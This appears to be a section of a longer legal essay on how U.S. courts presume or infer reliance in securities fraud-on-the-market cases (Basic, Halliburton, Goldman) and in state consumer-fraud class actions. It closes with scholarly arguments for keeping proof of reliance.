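The Sixth Circuit reasoned that *Affiliated Ute* solved a narrow problem, the difficulty of proving reliance on something nobody said. It rejected a Fourth Circuit rule that a single misrepresentation disqualifies a case from the presumption, because investors in a case that is 99 percent about omissions still face that difficulty. But few mixed cases are likely to pass the test, because they can fail it on any of four grounds. *Affiliated Ute* was a mixed case, since the bankers had misstated the market price in some sales. It would probably still pass, because the bankers may have said nothing to some sellers, and their commissions were a separate fact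 that the sellers had a right to know.

The second factor can be confusing because an investor who never opened FirstEnergy's annual report cannot prove direct reliance on it any more easily than Reed could prove reliance on silence. The factor makes sense only if it concerns whether there was a statement to rely on. Investors who did not see the statement must then use the other presumption, which is based on the market price.

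FirstEnergy's investors have so far kept their class action, although the ruling took away one of their legal arguments. Bloomberg Law's *FirstEnergy Investors Win Class Status Despite Appellate Setback* (2026) reports that the trial judge reaffirmed class status on April 30, 2026. He said that his original order had rested on two alternative grounds for presuming reliance and that the Sixth Circuit had removed only one. According to the legal news service Mealey's, in *Judge* (2026), he considered any question about the market-price presumption outside the limited task the Sixth Circuit had sent back to him.

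### A lie that reaches investors through the price

The market-price presumption comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Basic, Inc. v. Levinson* (1988). Basic made heat-resistant materials for the steel industry. In September 1976, Combustion Engineering began talking to Basic's managers about a merger. Starting in October 1977, Basic publicly denied three times that it was negotiating or knew of any reason for the heavy trading in its shares. In December 1978, its board endorsed Combustion's offer of $46 a share.

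The plaintiffs had sold their shares between the first denial and the announcement. The share price rose from about $20 to just over $30 over that period, so nearly all of them had made a profit. They complained that the denials had kept the price down and that they would otherwise have sold for more. Many of them had probably never seen a denial.

Only six justices took part in the case, and they approved the presumption four to two. The majority gave several reasons, two of them practical. People who trade on an impersonal market could only speculate about what they would have done without the misstatement, and requiring each investor to prove reliance would rule out a class action. The majority also reasoned that the presumption supported the policy of the 1934 Act, which Congress had passed partly so that investors could trust market prices.

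The majority also thought that the old rule suited face-to-face bargaining, around which the law of deceit had developed. In that setting, a buyer hears the seller's claims and decides for himself what they are worth. On a stock exchange, other traders do much of that assessment, and the investor receives the result as a price. The Court quoted a trial judge who had described the market as "the unpaid agent of the investor". If someone lies to your agent, and the agent then gives you bad advice, the lie has affected you even though you never heard it.

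Finally, the Court considered the presumption likely to be true. Recent studies tended to confirm that prices on well-developed markets reflect public information, and the Court found it hard to imagine an investor who did not rely on the market's integrity. The Court's other reasons (the difficulty of proof, the needs of class actions and the policy of the Act) are reasons to want a presumption, but they don't make it more probable that a particular investor relied on anything.

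To use the presumption, an investor must make four showings, which the U.S. Supreme Court restated in *Halliburton*:

- The misstatement was public. A lie that the market never heard could not have distorted the price.
- The misstatement was material. In securities law, this means that a reasonable investor would have thought it significantly altered the total mix of available information.
- The shares traded in an efficient market. Investors often support this with an event study, a statistical analysis of whether the share price tends to respond to news about the company.
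- The investor traded after the misstatement and before the truth came out. Otherwise she did not trade at a price affected by the lie.

Investors must prove all of these except materiality before a judge will certify the class. They can prove materiality later because the answer is the same for every investor. If the misstatement was immaterial, all their claims fail, and no individual questions remain to be tried.

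*Halliburton* also explained that the presumption has two parts. If the misstatement was public and material and the market was efficient, the court presumes that the misstatement affected the price. If the investor also bought or sold at the market price during the relevant period, the court presumes that she relied on the misstatement in doing so.

A defendant can therefore rebut the presumption in two ways. The first is to show that the misstatement did not affect the price. For example, Basic could have proved that the professional dealers who set the price of its shares already knew about the merger talks. It could also have shown that credible news of the talks had reached the market, which would have defeated the claims of anyone who sold afterward.

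The second way is to show that a particular investor did not rely on the price when trading. *Basic* gave the example of a shareholder who believed that the denials were false and the shares underpriced, but who sold anyway because of political pressure not to hold shares in certain businesses. He could not claim to have relied on a price he knew the company had manipulated.

### Three buyers at $46

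Suppose shares in a pump manufacturer trade at $40. The company falsely states in its quarterly report that it has won a large contract, and the price rises to $46. Nadia, Victor and an index fund each buy 100 shares at $46. Two months later, a newspaper reveals that there is no contract, and the price falls back to $40. Each buyer has lost $600.

Nadia read the report and bought because of the contract. She has a good claim even under the traditional rule, if the court believes her account of why she bought. Under the presumption, she does not have to prove what she would have done without the lie, and she can sue together with buyers who never saw the report.

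The index fund buys shares in every company on a published list, in fixed proportions, and nobody at the fund read the false report. Under the traditional rule, the fund would lose because it didn't know about the report. Under the presumption of reliance, it can recover on the basis that the lie affected the price it paid.

The company might reply that the fund would have bought at any price because its rules required it to. Justice Thomas made a similar point in *Halliburton*, where he listed investors who follow an index among those who trade without regard to whether the price is right. But the majority's general reasoning fits index funds fairly well. The majority thought that most investors treat the price as an unbiased estimate of value because they know they have little hope of beating the market through their own analysis of public information. Many people choose index funds for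 that reason, though this reasoning describes those savers better than it describes the fund's decision to buy this particular share.

Suppose Victor needs 100 more shares by the end of the day to be allowed to put a proposal to the shareholders' meeting. He would have paid $46 even if he had known that $6 of it was due to a lie. Under *Halliburton*, the presumption of reliance does not apply to a buyer who would have bought even knowing that fraud had tainted the price. Victor would have to prove that he relied directly on the report. He never read it, so he would lose, even though he overpaid by as much as Nadia did.

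Suppose instead that Victor liked the company and would have bought its shares at $40 if it had never mentioned a contract. The lie did not cause him to buy, but it caused him to pay $600 more, which he would not knowingly have done. The wording in *Halliburton* does not seem to exclude him. Ruth would be in the same position if she would still have bought the van knowing the truth about the timing belt, but would have paid $800 less.

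Even in the version where Victor's claim should fail, the company would have to find him among thousands of buyers and question him about his motives. The Supreme Court said in *Halliburton* that a defendant may "pick off the occasional class member" this way, but that this does not prevent a judge from certifying the class. Since such challenges are rare, Victor would probably collect his share of any settlement.

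### Do prices absorb public statements?

The presumption assumes that prices reflect public statements and that investors rely on prices. In *Halliburton*, investors alleged that the company had misled the market between 1999 and 2001 about its liability in asbestos lawsuits, its revenue from construction contracts and the benefits of a merger. Halliburton disputed both assumptions and asked the Supreme Court to abandon the presumption and require each investor to prove direct reliance.

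The first claim is related to the efficient capital markets hypothesis. In the version *Basic* drew on, an average investor cannot beat the market by trading on public information, because the price already reflects it. Economists widely accepted this in the 1980s, but many later came to doubt it.

Justice Thomas, joined by Justices Scalia and Alito, set out the critics' evidence in a separate opinion. Traders react quickly to a merger announcement or a prominent newspaper article, but they may be slow to take in a technical filing, or ignore it altogether. In a case involving the drug company Merck, the share price fell steeply after the *Wall Street Journal* published information that the company had already disclosed in an SEC filing. Prices also swing without news and can stay far from the value of the underlying business for long periods.

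Basic's own share price is another awkward example, because it repeatedly hit record highs while the company was denying the merger talks. Justice White, dissenting, suspected that many traders did not believe the denials. Even the majority in *Basic* acknowledged in a footnote that it was odd that three statements could mislead an efficient, "information-hungry" market for fourteen months, but it left the matter for trial.

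Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority in *Halliburton*, answered that the presumption had never required a strong theory of efficiency. He said it rests on the "fairly modest premise" that market professionals generally pay attention to important public statements about companies, and that this affects share prices. Even the economist Robert Shiller, a leading critic of the hypothesis, had written in 2013 that prices of course reflect available information. Halliburton itself conceded that prices generally respond to new and material information.

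The majority also distinguished between the accuracy of a price and the effect of a lie on it. Suppose the pump manufacturer was really worth only $30 a share, and a craze for pump companies had pushed the price to $40. Although the price was already wrong, the lie raised it to $46, and anyone who bought then paid $6 more than they would have without the lie. Evidence of bubbles and crashes therefore does little to undermine the presumption.

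The Merck example is a bigger problem because it suggests that an important public statement can leave the price of a heavily traded share unchanged. Halliburton argued that efficiency is a matter of degree, so courts should not treat a market as either efficient or inefficient. A lie might distort the price in a generally inefficient market and have no effect in a generally efficient one. The majority accepted that this can happen, but thought the remedy was to let the defendant rebut the presumption by proving that the particular misstatement did not affect the price.

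### Do investors trust the price?

In *Basic*, the Supreme Court said that an investor who trades at the market price "does so in reliance on the integrity of that price". It supported this mostly with common sense, quoting a trial judge who asked, "Who would knowingly roll the dice in a crooked crap game?"

Justice White replied that many people trade because they think the price is wrong. He also found the idea of a price's "integrity" mystifying, because it implies that a share has some true value apart from what people will pay for it. If investors believed that every price matched that value, he thought, many would have no reason to go to the trouble and expense of trading.

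Justice Thomas developed the objection in *Halliburton*. Value investors look for shares that the market has underpriced, so they are betting against the market price. Other people trade to raise cash, reduce their taxes or rebalance a portfolio, and may not care whether the price is right. He quoted a 1995 article by the law professor Lynn Stout, who wrote that, on the available evidence, disagreement among investors accounted for the "lion's share" of share trading.

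One of the majority's two answers was that the Court in *Basic* had presumed only that *most* investors rely on the market price. Thomas pointed out that *Basic* contained no such qualification, and that neither opinion contained any evidence about most investors beyond a "judicial hunch".

The other answer was that value investors rely on the price too. They expect to profit when the market recognizes what a company is worth, and that happens only if the price eventually reflects public information. They also have to estimate how far the current price is from the right one, and a lie can distort that estimate. Thomas considered this irrelevant, arguing that an investor who believes today's price is wrong cannot say he bought because he trusted it.

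If "relying on the price" means believing the price is correct, Thomas has the better argument. But investors may rely on a weaker belief, that nobody has tampered with the price. A value investor who thinks the pump manufacturer is worth $60 a share would still object to paying $46 if he knew that $6 came from an invented contract, because he could wait and buy at $40. On this reading, nearly every ordinary buyer relies on the price, and the exceptions are people like Victor with his deadline.

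On the weaker reading, however, an investor need only have relied on the absence of a lie. Almost anyone who overpaid because of a lie will meet that requirement, so proving reliance adds little to proving that the lie distorted the price. This problem underlies White and Thomas's objection that the presumption turns fraud law into a form of insurance for investors.

The majority in *Halliburton* kept the presumption because the company had not shown the "special justification" the Court requires to overturn a long-standing precedent. It did not settle which side was right about how investors think. It noted that Congress could change the rule at any time. Congress had passed major laws on investors' suits in 1995 and 1998 without changing the presumption, although Thomas warned against treating that inaction as approval.

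### Evidence that the lie did not affect the price

The first of Halliburton's two fallback proposals was to make investors prove price impact, that is, that the particular misstatement affected the share price, instead of proving that the market was generally efficient. The Court rejected this proposal because it would have removed the first half of the presumption.

The second proposal was to let defendants disprove price impact before the judge certifies a class. Everyone agreed that they could do so at trial, but the appeals court had held that they could not do so before certification. The Supreme Court sided with Halliburton. It imagined a company that submits a study of how its share price responded to six events, including the alleged lie, to show that its market is inefficient. The judge finds that the market is efficient, but also that the lie had no effect on the price. Under the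 appeals court's rule, the judge would have to ignore the second finding and certify the class, even though the only basis for presuming that its members relied on the lie had disappeared.

If the statement had no price impact, only buyers like Nadia could continue with their claims, and each would have to prove that she relied on the statement herself. Price impact therefore bears directly on whether the case can proceed as a class action. The Court sent the case back so that Halliburton could present its evidence.

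Price impact is hardest to judge when a lie keeps a price from falling. Suppose the pump manufacturer's shares already trade at $46 because of a real contract, which the customer then cancels. The company says the contract is still in force, and the price stays at $46. An event study of that day would find no movement, although the truth would have lowered the price to $40. Investors in such cases usually argue that the size of the fall when the truth comes out shows how much the lie had been holding the price up.

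The Supreme Court considered this kind of argument in *Goldman Sachs Group v. Arkansas Teacher Retirement System* (2021). As the Sixth Circuit describes the case, the investors claimed that Goldman had kept its share price inflated by repeatedly misstating how it handled conflicts of interest. The statements were very general, such as that its clients' interests always came first and that integrity and honesty were at the heart of its business.

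The Court held that a judge deciding whether to certify a class should consider how generic a statement was as evidence of whether it affected the price, even though that evidence also bears on materiality, which the judge must leave for later. It reasoned that a fall in the price is weaker evidence that the earlier statement affected the price when that statement was vague and the later news specific. If the pump manufacturer had said only that it valued its customers, and its shares fell by $6 on news that its largest customer had left, the fall would probably reflect the loss of the customer and would not show that the earlier remark had been adding $6 to the price.

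The Court also held that the defendant must persuade the judge that the misstatement more likely than not had no effect on the price. Producing some evidence of this is not enough. If the pump manufacturer's expert and the investors' expert are equally convincing, the presumption stands and the index fund remains in the class.

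## Consumer class actions: when a court infers that everyone relied

The index fund that bought shares in the pump manufacturer can stay in the class because it paid the same market price as everyone else, and the lie had raised that price. People who buy freezers or cigarettes usually have no such shared price. Stores charge different amounts, no professional traders reprice the goods within minutes of an advertisement, and people buy the same thing for different reasons. Consumers who sue as a group must therefore connect the lie to each buyer in some other way, or sue under a statute that does not require every buyer to have relied on it. State courts have developed much of the law on both approaches, and they disagree about how far to extend them.

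### A memorized sales pitch

In the late 1960s, the Bay Area Meat Company sold frozen food and freezers on installment contracts to families in two California counties. In *Vasquez v. Superior Court*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1971, 37 customers sued the company and its finance companies for fraud on behalf of about 200. They said the salesmen had told every family that the freezer was of high quality, had a lifetime guarantee and was sold at a reasonable retail price. They alleged that the price was at least twice a reasonable one. They also said the salesmen had promised that the food came at wholesale rates, that each order would last at least seven months, and that the savings on food would pay for the freezer.

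The trial judge ruled that consumers could not bring class actions for fraud. The defendants defended the ruling by arguing that each sale involved a separate conversation, so each customer would have to testify about what the salesman said and whether it affected the decision to buy.

The California Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. The customers alleged that the salesmen had memorized and recited a standard statement based on a printed manual. If the customers could prove this, a court could infer that every family had heard the same claims. The defendants denied that a standard manual existed, but at this early stage the court had to assume that the complaint was true and leave that dispute for trial.

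The customers could also prove as a group that most of the claims were false, for example by comparing the freezers' prices with those in stores. The promise of seven months' food was harder to disprove for the whole group, because families eat different amounts. But the company sold its food in standard packs, such as Pack F, which held 119 pounds of beef and 123 pounds of other meats, vegetables and fruit juices. The court thought the salesmen had probably used a formula to match packs to families, and evidence about average consumption could show that the formula was wrong.

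The California Supreme Court held that if the salesmen had made material misrepresentations to all the customers, "at least an inference of reliance would arise as to the entire class". It applied an older California rule that the circumstances of a deal are often better evidence of why someone agreed to it than the person's own testimony. The false claims had to be a substantial factor in each family's decision, but not the only reason for it. The court did not decide whether class-wide reliance should be treated as an inference or a presumption, and it allowed the defendants to rebut it with evidence.

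The court drew two inferences. It inferred first that every family heard the claims. That depends on how the company trained its salesmen, and a memorized script is good evidence that they all made the same claims. The court also inferred that the families bought because of the claims, which is less certain. Some may have wanted the convenience of home delivery or given in to a persistent salesman. Still, few people would knowingly go into debt to pay double for a freezer.

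The court also had practical reasons for wanting class actions. Most of the customers owed less than $1,300. The defendants argued that a public agency could protect customers better than a private suit, but California's attorney general disagreed. He told the court that his office received 10,000 consumer complaints a year, and that its consumer fraud division had fewer people than the average small law firm representing sellers.

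### Buyers who never heard the statement

In *Mirkin v. Wasserman* (1993), investors asked the California Supreme Court to extend *Vasquez* to people who had not encountered the deception. The case concerned Maxicare, which ran health plans in 14 states. Its shares fell from $28.50 in 1986 to $1.50 in 1988 as it reported large losses. The investors sued for deceit under state law, claiming that false statements about the company's finances had inflated the share price. They conceded that they could not claim to have read or heard any of those statements.

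The investors argued that California already presumed reliance whenever a misstatement was material. The court rejected this by five votes to two, holding that the inference in *Vasquez* arises only when the same misrepresentations have "actually been communicated to each member of a class". Under *Mirkin*, a court can infer that a buyer relied on a statement only if the statement reached the buyer. Justice Mosk, who had written the opinion in *Vasquez*, joined an opinion dissenting in part.

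The investors then asked the California Supreme Court to add the fraud-on-the-market theory to the state's law of deceit. The court answered that they already had remedies under federal law and under a California securities statute, which let people recover if they had traded at a price affected by certain deliberate misstatements. But a deceit claim allowed more time to sue and offered the chance of punitive damages. The legislature had given the statute a shorter time limit partly to balance the advantage of not having to prove reliance, and the investors wanted that advantage without the shorter limit. The court added that class actions exist to enforce people's rights, so judges should not change those rights to make class actions easier.

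James Jaconette argued in *Fraud-on-the-Market Theory in State Law Securities-Fraud Suits* (1995) that the court had mishandled older cases that accepted reliance on a market. He also thought legislatures and judges could control excessive punitive damages in other ways. The court's strongest argument is about the legislature's bargain, but it holds only where a statute offers plaintiffs another remedy.

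### When somebody else receives the lie

A lie can also reach the buyer through another person. In one case that the California Supreme Court discussed in *Mirkin*, a car dealer sold a car to a second dealer as if the title were good, and the second dealer repeated this to a customer. When a lender with a claim on the car repossessed it, the customer could sue the first dealer. In another case, a developer built houses on landfill and gave the first buyers an incomplete account of the remedial work. A later owner could sue the developer, because the developer had reason to expect the first buyers to repeat that account.

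In these cases, the plaintiff eventually received the misleading message. Sometimes a plaintiff can recover without receiving it, if someone acting for the plaintiff did. For example, patients injured by drugs have recovered for breach of warranty without seeing the manufacturers' claims, because their doctors relied on those claims as the patients' agents.

In 1983, the same court considered a harder case, about advertisements that allegedly told children that sugared cereals were good for them. The children saw the advertisements, but their parents bought the cereal. The court thought most children had probably just asked for the cereal without repeating the health claims. It still said it was enough that a company misled one group in order to influence the eventual buyer, and succeeded in doing so.

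In *Mirkin*, the court called this sentence "enigmatic" and read it to mean only that children cannot be expected to pass on claims precisely. That reading is hard to reconcile with the earlier opinion, which did not require the children to pass on the claims at all. A parent who never hears the health claims but buys the cereal because a child begs for it is in much the same position as the mother who paid for the painting in *Rosen v. Spanierman*.

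### One smoker's reliance for a whole class

Unlike the law of deceit, California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits advertising that is likely to deceive the public, a test much like the FTC's. Private plaintiffs can get restitution (the return of money the business took from them) and an order to stop the practice, but not damages.

Until 2004, anyone could sue under this law on the public's behalf, even someone who had lost nothing. Some lawyers used it to threaten small businesses over trivial violations and collect settlements of a few thousand dollars. Voters responded by passing Proposition 64, which limited private suits to people who had lost money or property "as a result of" the unfair practice.

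*In re Tobacco II Cases*, decided by the California Supreme Court in 2009, concerned who had to meet this requirement in a class action. The plaintiffs said that tobacco companies had spent decades misleading the public about addiction and disease. The class covered everyone who had smoked at least one cigarette in California between June 1993 and April 2001 and had been exposed to the companies' marketing. After Proposition 64 passed, the trial judge ended the class action because he thought each smoker would have to show that they had encountered the false statements and bought cigarettes as a result.

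The California Supreme Court reversed his order by four votes to three. According to Gibson Dunn (2009), a law firm, the justices agreed unanimously that a named plaintiff must prove actual reliance, but they split over whether this new requirement also applied to unnamed class members. The majority held that it did not. It pointed out that Proposition 64 referred to a single "claimant" and that the ballot materials never mentioned changing how class actions work. The voters had also left unchanged a provision that lets courts return money that "may have been acquired" through an unfair practice. Justice Baxter, who dissented on this point, thought the voters had made a "sea change" in the law.

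The majority also made reliance easier for the named plaintiffs to prove. A false statement need only have played a substantial part in their decision, and if it was material, the court would presume or at least infer that they relied on it. If the companies had run a long advertising campaign, the plaintiffs did not have to identify a particular advertisement. The California Supreme Court drew on two earlier cases in which smokers testified that advertising had influenced them to start but could not name any specific advertisement. Both smokers had known that smoking was controversial, but they had believed the industry's assurances that nobody had proved a link to disease.

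This is sensible for someone who took up smoking as a teenager decades earlier, since few people remember which advertisement persuaded them. But it means that one smoker's testimony can lead to refunds for people who would have smoked anyway. The majority held that the statute made the other smokers' reliance irrelevant, rather than inferring that they had all relied on the companies' statements, as the court in *Vasquez* might have done. It reasoned that a business should not keep money it obtained through deception. That reason fits restitution, which takes back what the business gained, better than it fits damages for a buyer's loss.

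According to the Daily Journal's *Class Actions After Tobacco II*, a consensus emerged after the decision that the named plaintiff must still show, at least, that the other class members were exposed to the alleged misstatements.

### A bank fee in New York

New York's consumer statute, Section 349 of the General Business Law, does not require even the named plaintiff to prove reliance. *Stutman v. Chemical Bank* (2000), a New York Court of Appeals case, involved a couple who had borrowed $175,000 to buy an apartment. Their loan agreement allowed them to repay early without "any prepayment charge". When they refinanced with Citibank, Chemical Bank charged them a $275 "attorney's fee" to exchange the loan documents for Citibank's check. They paid under protest and sued on behalf of all borrowers in their position.

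A lower court dismissed the claim because the couple would very probably have taken the loan even if they had known about the fee. The New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, said this was the wrong test. The couple had to show that the deception caused their loss, but not that they would otherwise have refused the loan. They claimed that the bank had led them to believe they would not have to pay a fee and then charged them one. If that was true, they had lost $275 whether or not they would have taken the loan knowing about the fee.

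They still lost, because the court found nothing deceptive in the agreement. A prepayment charge is a penalty for repaying early, but the bank had charged the couple for sending someone to Citibank. They admitted that they could have avoided the fee by bringing cash or a certified check to the bank.

Dropping the reliance requirement helps plaintiffs most with hidden charges like the one alleged here, because the charge is a separate sum and a bank's records will usually show who paid it. It helps less when a seller exaggerates what a product can do, because a buyer who would have paid the same price without the false claim may struggle to identify any loss. New York courts do not let plaintiffs treat the deception itself as the injury, according to a case summary in the New York Appellate Digest.

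Even within New York, a plaintiff can face different reliance rules for different claims in the same suit. The New York Court of Appeals repeated in 2012 that Section 349 does not require reliance, correcting a lower court that had required it. But common-law fraud still requires reliance, as the New York Appellate Division confirmed in 2026 in *Michael Gangi Plumbing & Heating Contrs., Inc. v World Bus. Lenders*. That decision also upheld the dismissal of one plaintiff's Section 349 claim, because the section does not cover a private dispute unique to the parties.

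### A gasoline price that affected every driver

Illinois's consumer statute also has no separate reliance element, but the state's highest court has interpreted it much less favorably to plaintiffs. The attorney general can act against a deceptive practice even if it misled nobody, but a private plaintiff must have suffered actual damage "as a result of" the deception.

In the Illinois Supreme Court case *Oliveira v. Amoco Oil Company*, Mark Oliveira tried to meet that requirement with something like the fraud-on-the-market theory. He alleged that Amoco's advertisements for its premium gasolines claimed, without scientific support, that its Ultimate gasoline was better for engines and the environment than other premium brands, and that its clear color demonstrated this. Oliveira did not say he had seen any of the advertisements. He said they had increased demand, which let Amoco charge more,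 so everyone who bought the gasoline had overpaid.

An economics professor, William Latham, supported him. Latham thought the advertisements had probably caused a substantial part of the price difference between Amoco's premium and other grades, and that statistical methods could measure the effect. But he assumed that the advertisements were misleading and had influenced consumers.

An appeals court accepted the theory, but the Illinois Supreme Court rejected it in *Oliveira* in 2002. The court reasoned that Oliveira could not have believed he was buying gasoline that improved engine performance if he had never encountered the claim, and it quoted that passage two years later in *Shannon v. Boise Cascade Corp.* Chief Justice Harrison, dissenting in *Oliveira*, agreed that somebody must have been deceived but did not think it had to be the plaintiff.

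The dissent has a point that false advertisements can raise the price of premium gasoline for everyone if they persuade enough drivers to want it. Even a driver who fills up at Amoco only because it is next to her office may then pay more, which puts her in much the same position as the index fund. But drivers do not usually treat the price at a gas station as an expert assessment of the gasoline, in the way that *Basic* assumed investors treat a share price. It is also harder to tell how much of a gasoline price comes from a particular claim, since a company's brand, locations and costs can all affect the price.

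The later case, *Shannon*, concerned composite wood siding on houses. The homeowners argued that without deceptive marketing there would have been no market for the siding, so nobody would have installed it on their homes. The Illinois Supreme Court considered this almost identical to Oliveira's theory. But according to FindLaw's *A Recent Illinois Supreme Court Decision May Have Nationwide Importance*, the homeowners might have won with evidence that a builder, architect or contractor had heard the false claims. That would resemble the case of the doctors who relied on a drug company's claims, because the person who chose the product would have been deceived, even if the homeowner was not.

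### Pennsylvania and the honest mistake

Pennsylvania's consumer statute lists twenty prohibited practices and adds a general clause against other deceptive conduct, as the Pennsylvania Supreme Court (2026) explained in a suit against Ricoh. The state's courts have been stricter about reliance than New York's, as a 2001 case brought by a buyer of Sunoco gasoline showed.

In 2021, Pennsylvania's highest court relaxed a different requirement, which concerned the defendant's state of mind. The plaintiffs, the Greggs, had made investments and bought insurance on the advice of an Ameriprise salesman, according to Marshall Dennehey's *Pennsylvania Supreme Court Imposes Strict Liability Standard Arising Under 'Catchall' Provision* (2021). Ameriprise argued that the Greggs had to prove a culpable state of mind. The National Law Review (2023) reports that the court disagreed by four votes to three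 and upheld a ruling that conduct violates the general clause if it has a tendency or capacity to deceive.

Lawyers call this strict liability because an honest mistake is no longer a defense under the general clause. The ruling concerned what the seller knew or intended. It did not remove the need for buyers to show that they relied on the mistake, and the Greggs had in fact followed the salesman's advice.

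### When the inference is reasonable

Courts are most willing to infer reliance when everyone received the same message. In *Vasquez*, the California Supreme Court contrasted the freezer salesmen's script with the varied statements in a 1968 case brought by creditors of a failing property developer. The creditors said that the defendants had hidden the developer's troubles. Because the defendants had made some statements to the whole group, some to individual creditors and others to public officials, the court in that case required separate proof of what had reached each creditor and whether that creditor had relied on it.

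There must also be good evidence that the message reached everyone. In the California Supreme Court case *Occidental Land, Inc. v. Superior Court* (1976), homeowners said that a developer had misstated the cost of maintaining their subdivision. The figures were in a public report, which each buyer had to read and confirm in writing that they had read. Some may have signed without reading it, but this is about as much evidence as a court could expect. The evidence in *Tobacco II* was weaker because smokers did not all see the same advertisements, although almost all of them must have seen some over decades of advertising.

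The message must be material too, but materiality alone does not show why people bought. Better engine performance would matter to many drivers, yet the trial judge in *Oliveira* refused to certify a class because "so many variables" could lead someone to buy a particular gasoline, including the station's location and other services. The borrowers in *CGC Holding*, by contrast, had no plausible reason to pay their advance fees unless they believed the lenders were genuine.

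Suppose a company telephones a thousand people and reads them all the same script, which falsely says that its $60 water filter removes lead. If the filter does nothing else, almost everyone who buys it must have believed the claim. If it also chills the water and improves the taste, some people will have bought it for those reasons, so a purchase is much weaker evidence of reliance, even though the lie is the same and just as important. A purchase would be stronger evidence if the company also sold an otherwise identical filter for $25 without the claim about lead, since buyers would have had little other reason to pay the extra $35.

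Finally, the seller must have a chance to show that some buyers did not rely on the deception, as the Colorado Supreme Court insisted in *Medved*. If a freezer salesman dropped the script and told one family what the freezer was really worth, for instance, that family should lose its claim, but the other customers could still sue together. In *Vasquez*, the court said that a class action can continue as long as the questions needing separate answers are not too numerous or substantial.

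## The case for keeping proof of reliance

A court that infers reliance for a whole class will sometimes be wrong about particular buyers. This worries supporters of the traditional rule, but their main objections would apply even if the inferences were usually right. They argue that a person who did not rely on a lie has no complaint of deceit, that judges had no authority to change the rule for investors, and that defendants should be able to question the people they have to pay.

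### Deceit as interference with a choice

Torts protect particular interests. Trespass protects an owner's control of her land, and negligence often protects people from bodily injury. Goldberg and colleagues argue that deceit protects a person's interest in making certain choices without being misinformed by others. A lie interferes with that interest only if it influences the person's decision. On this view, reliance is part of the wrong itself, just as having rights in the land is part of a claim for trespass.

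One of their examples is *Wilkinson v. Downton*, an English case from 1897. As a practical joke, a man told a woman that her husband had been in a terrible accident. She paid for someone to go by train to help him, and the shock made her seriously ill. The court let her recover the fare as damages for fraud, because she had spent the money in the belief that the story was true. But most of the jury's award was for the shock, and the court held that this was not a loss from fraud, because the news itself had made her ill, not any decision she took because of it. She kept the full award only because the court recognized a separate wrong of deliberately causing someone physical harm.

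The theory also explains why people lose fraud claims over lies told to somebody else. In a 1968 New York case, a woman said her estranged husband's lover had lied to others to replace her as the beneficiary of his life insurance. She had suffered exactly the loss the lover intended, but the lover had not deceived her. A man in Alabama lost a similar claim in 1995 after his employer fired him because of lies about him.

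Goldberg and colleagues find the same pattern elsewhere in tort law. In one case, a doctor's alleged carelessness left a patient needing a kidney transplant, and the patient's father donated a kidney. The father could not sue for malpractice, because the doctor's duty was to the son. They conclude that anyone who wants to drop the reliance requirement must explain why fraud should be an exception to the general rule that plaintiffs can sue only over wrongs to themselves.

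Green, in *Apportionment, Victim Reliance, and Fraud*, disagrees. He thinks reliance serves only to show that the lie caused the loss, or perhaps that there was any harm, and he doubts that a single theory can describe tort law. *Consumer Fraud, Misrepresentation and Reliance* argues that the law of misrepresentation should drop the reliance requirement altogether.

The case for requiring reliance depends largely on the purpose of tort law. Goldberg and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement interferes with deterring wrongdoing and compensating innocent people, but they think tort law's main purpose is to let people seek redress from those who have wronged them. Their cases show convincingly that courts treat reliance and causation as different things, but are weaker evidence that courts *should*. Goldberg and colleagues say the mother who paid for the painting in *Rosen v. Spanierman*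 might have had a claim for breach of contract, but she apparently did not pursue one in time. Even if she accepted that the dealer had tricked only her daughter and son-in-law, she could still ask why fraud law should not cover a loss that his lie had caused.

### Fraud on the market as a separate tort

In 2006, Goldberg, Sebok and Zipursky read *Basic* as creating a genuine presumption of reliance. Defendants could rebut it, it covered only public misstatements about publicly traded securities, and the Supreme Court had justified it largely by the difficulty of proving reliance directly. By 2013, Goldberg and Zipursky had come to think that the Court had instead recognized fraud on the market as a separate tort, without admitting it. They argued that this tort allows investors to recover for losses caused by intentional misstatements, whether or not the investors relied on them.

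This is probably the best reply to the argument from the nature of the wrong, and it comes from two of the scholars who made that argument. The index fund that bought shares in the pump manufacturer can complain that the lie made it overpay, but not that the company tricked it into buying, because nobody at the fund read the false report. Courts already recognize other torts in which a lie injures someone who never believed it, such as wrongful interference with an expected benefit. Goldberg and colleagues noted in 2006 that a modern court might let the woman who lost the life insurance sue on that basis.

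Goldberg and Zipursky also think that an investor in a class action is suing over a wrong to herself, although a different one from deceit. They reject the view, common among academic critics of the Court, that these suits exist only to protect the market and that damages are investors' reward for helping to enforce the law.

One difficulty is telling real victims from investors who knowingly took a risk and lost. Goldberg and Zipursky answer that the Supreme Court has addressed this by requiring investors to prove that the misstatement caused them an economic loss.

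Present law also does not quite fit their description. Victor overpaid because of the lie, so he should recover if reliance is irrelevant. But under *Halliburton* he loses the presumption of reliance, because he would have paid $46 anyway because of his deadline. Courts would have to abandon that defense or find a new justification for it.

The proposal also leaves open whether judges may create such a tort. Goldberg and Zipursky assume that federal courts can create new rights to sue under existing statutes. But if the Court created a new tort in *Basic* while claiming only to make an old one easier to prove, that gives some support to the dissenters' complaint that it was changing the law without Congress.

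### What Congress required in 1934

Justice White made that complaint in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Basic, Inc. v. Levinson* (1988). His best evidence was the history of Section 18 of the Securities Exchange Act, which expressly lets investors sue over certain misleading statements. The first draft covered anyone who bought or sold a security whose price the statement "may have" affected. Critics objected at congressional hearings that the draft did not properly require reliance, and Congress added the requirement. Sam Rayburn, who chaired the House committee, told his colleagues, "This objection has been met." White thought the majority was reviving much the same idea that Congress had rejected.

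He also doubted that judges were qualified to rewrite the law of fraud based on economic theory. The Court had no staff economists and no way to test the studies it cited, so he would have left the change to Congress.

Justice Thomas developed the argument in *Halliburton*. Plaintiffs in other class actions must prove that common questions outweigh individual ones, but investors can presume the fact that makes reliance a common question. Judges had created both the right to sue under Rule 10b-5 and the presumption, so he thought it was up to them to correct the mistake.

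The history of Section 18 counts against the majority's position, but not decisively. The rejected draft would have made reliance irrelevant, whereas *Basic* kept it as an element and let defendants disprove it. That difference matters less if defendants can rarely use the defense. The investors in *Halliburton* also argued that Section 10(b), the basis for Rule 10b-5, is less like Section 18 than like Section 9 of the Act, which does not require actual reliance. The U.S. Supreme Court said it did not need to decide which section was the better model, because *Basic* had already rejected the argument from Section 18.

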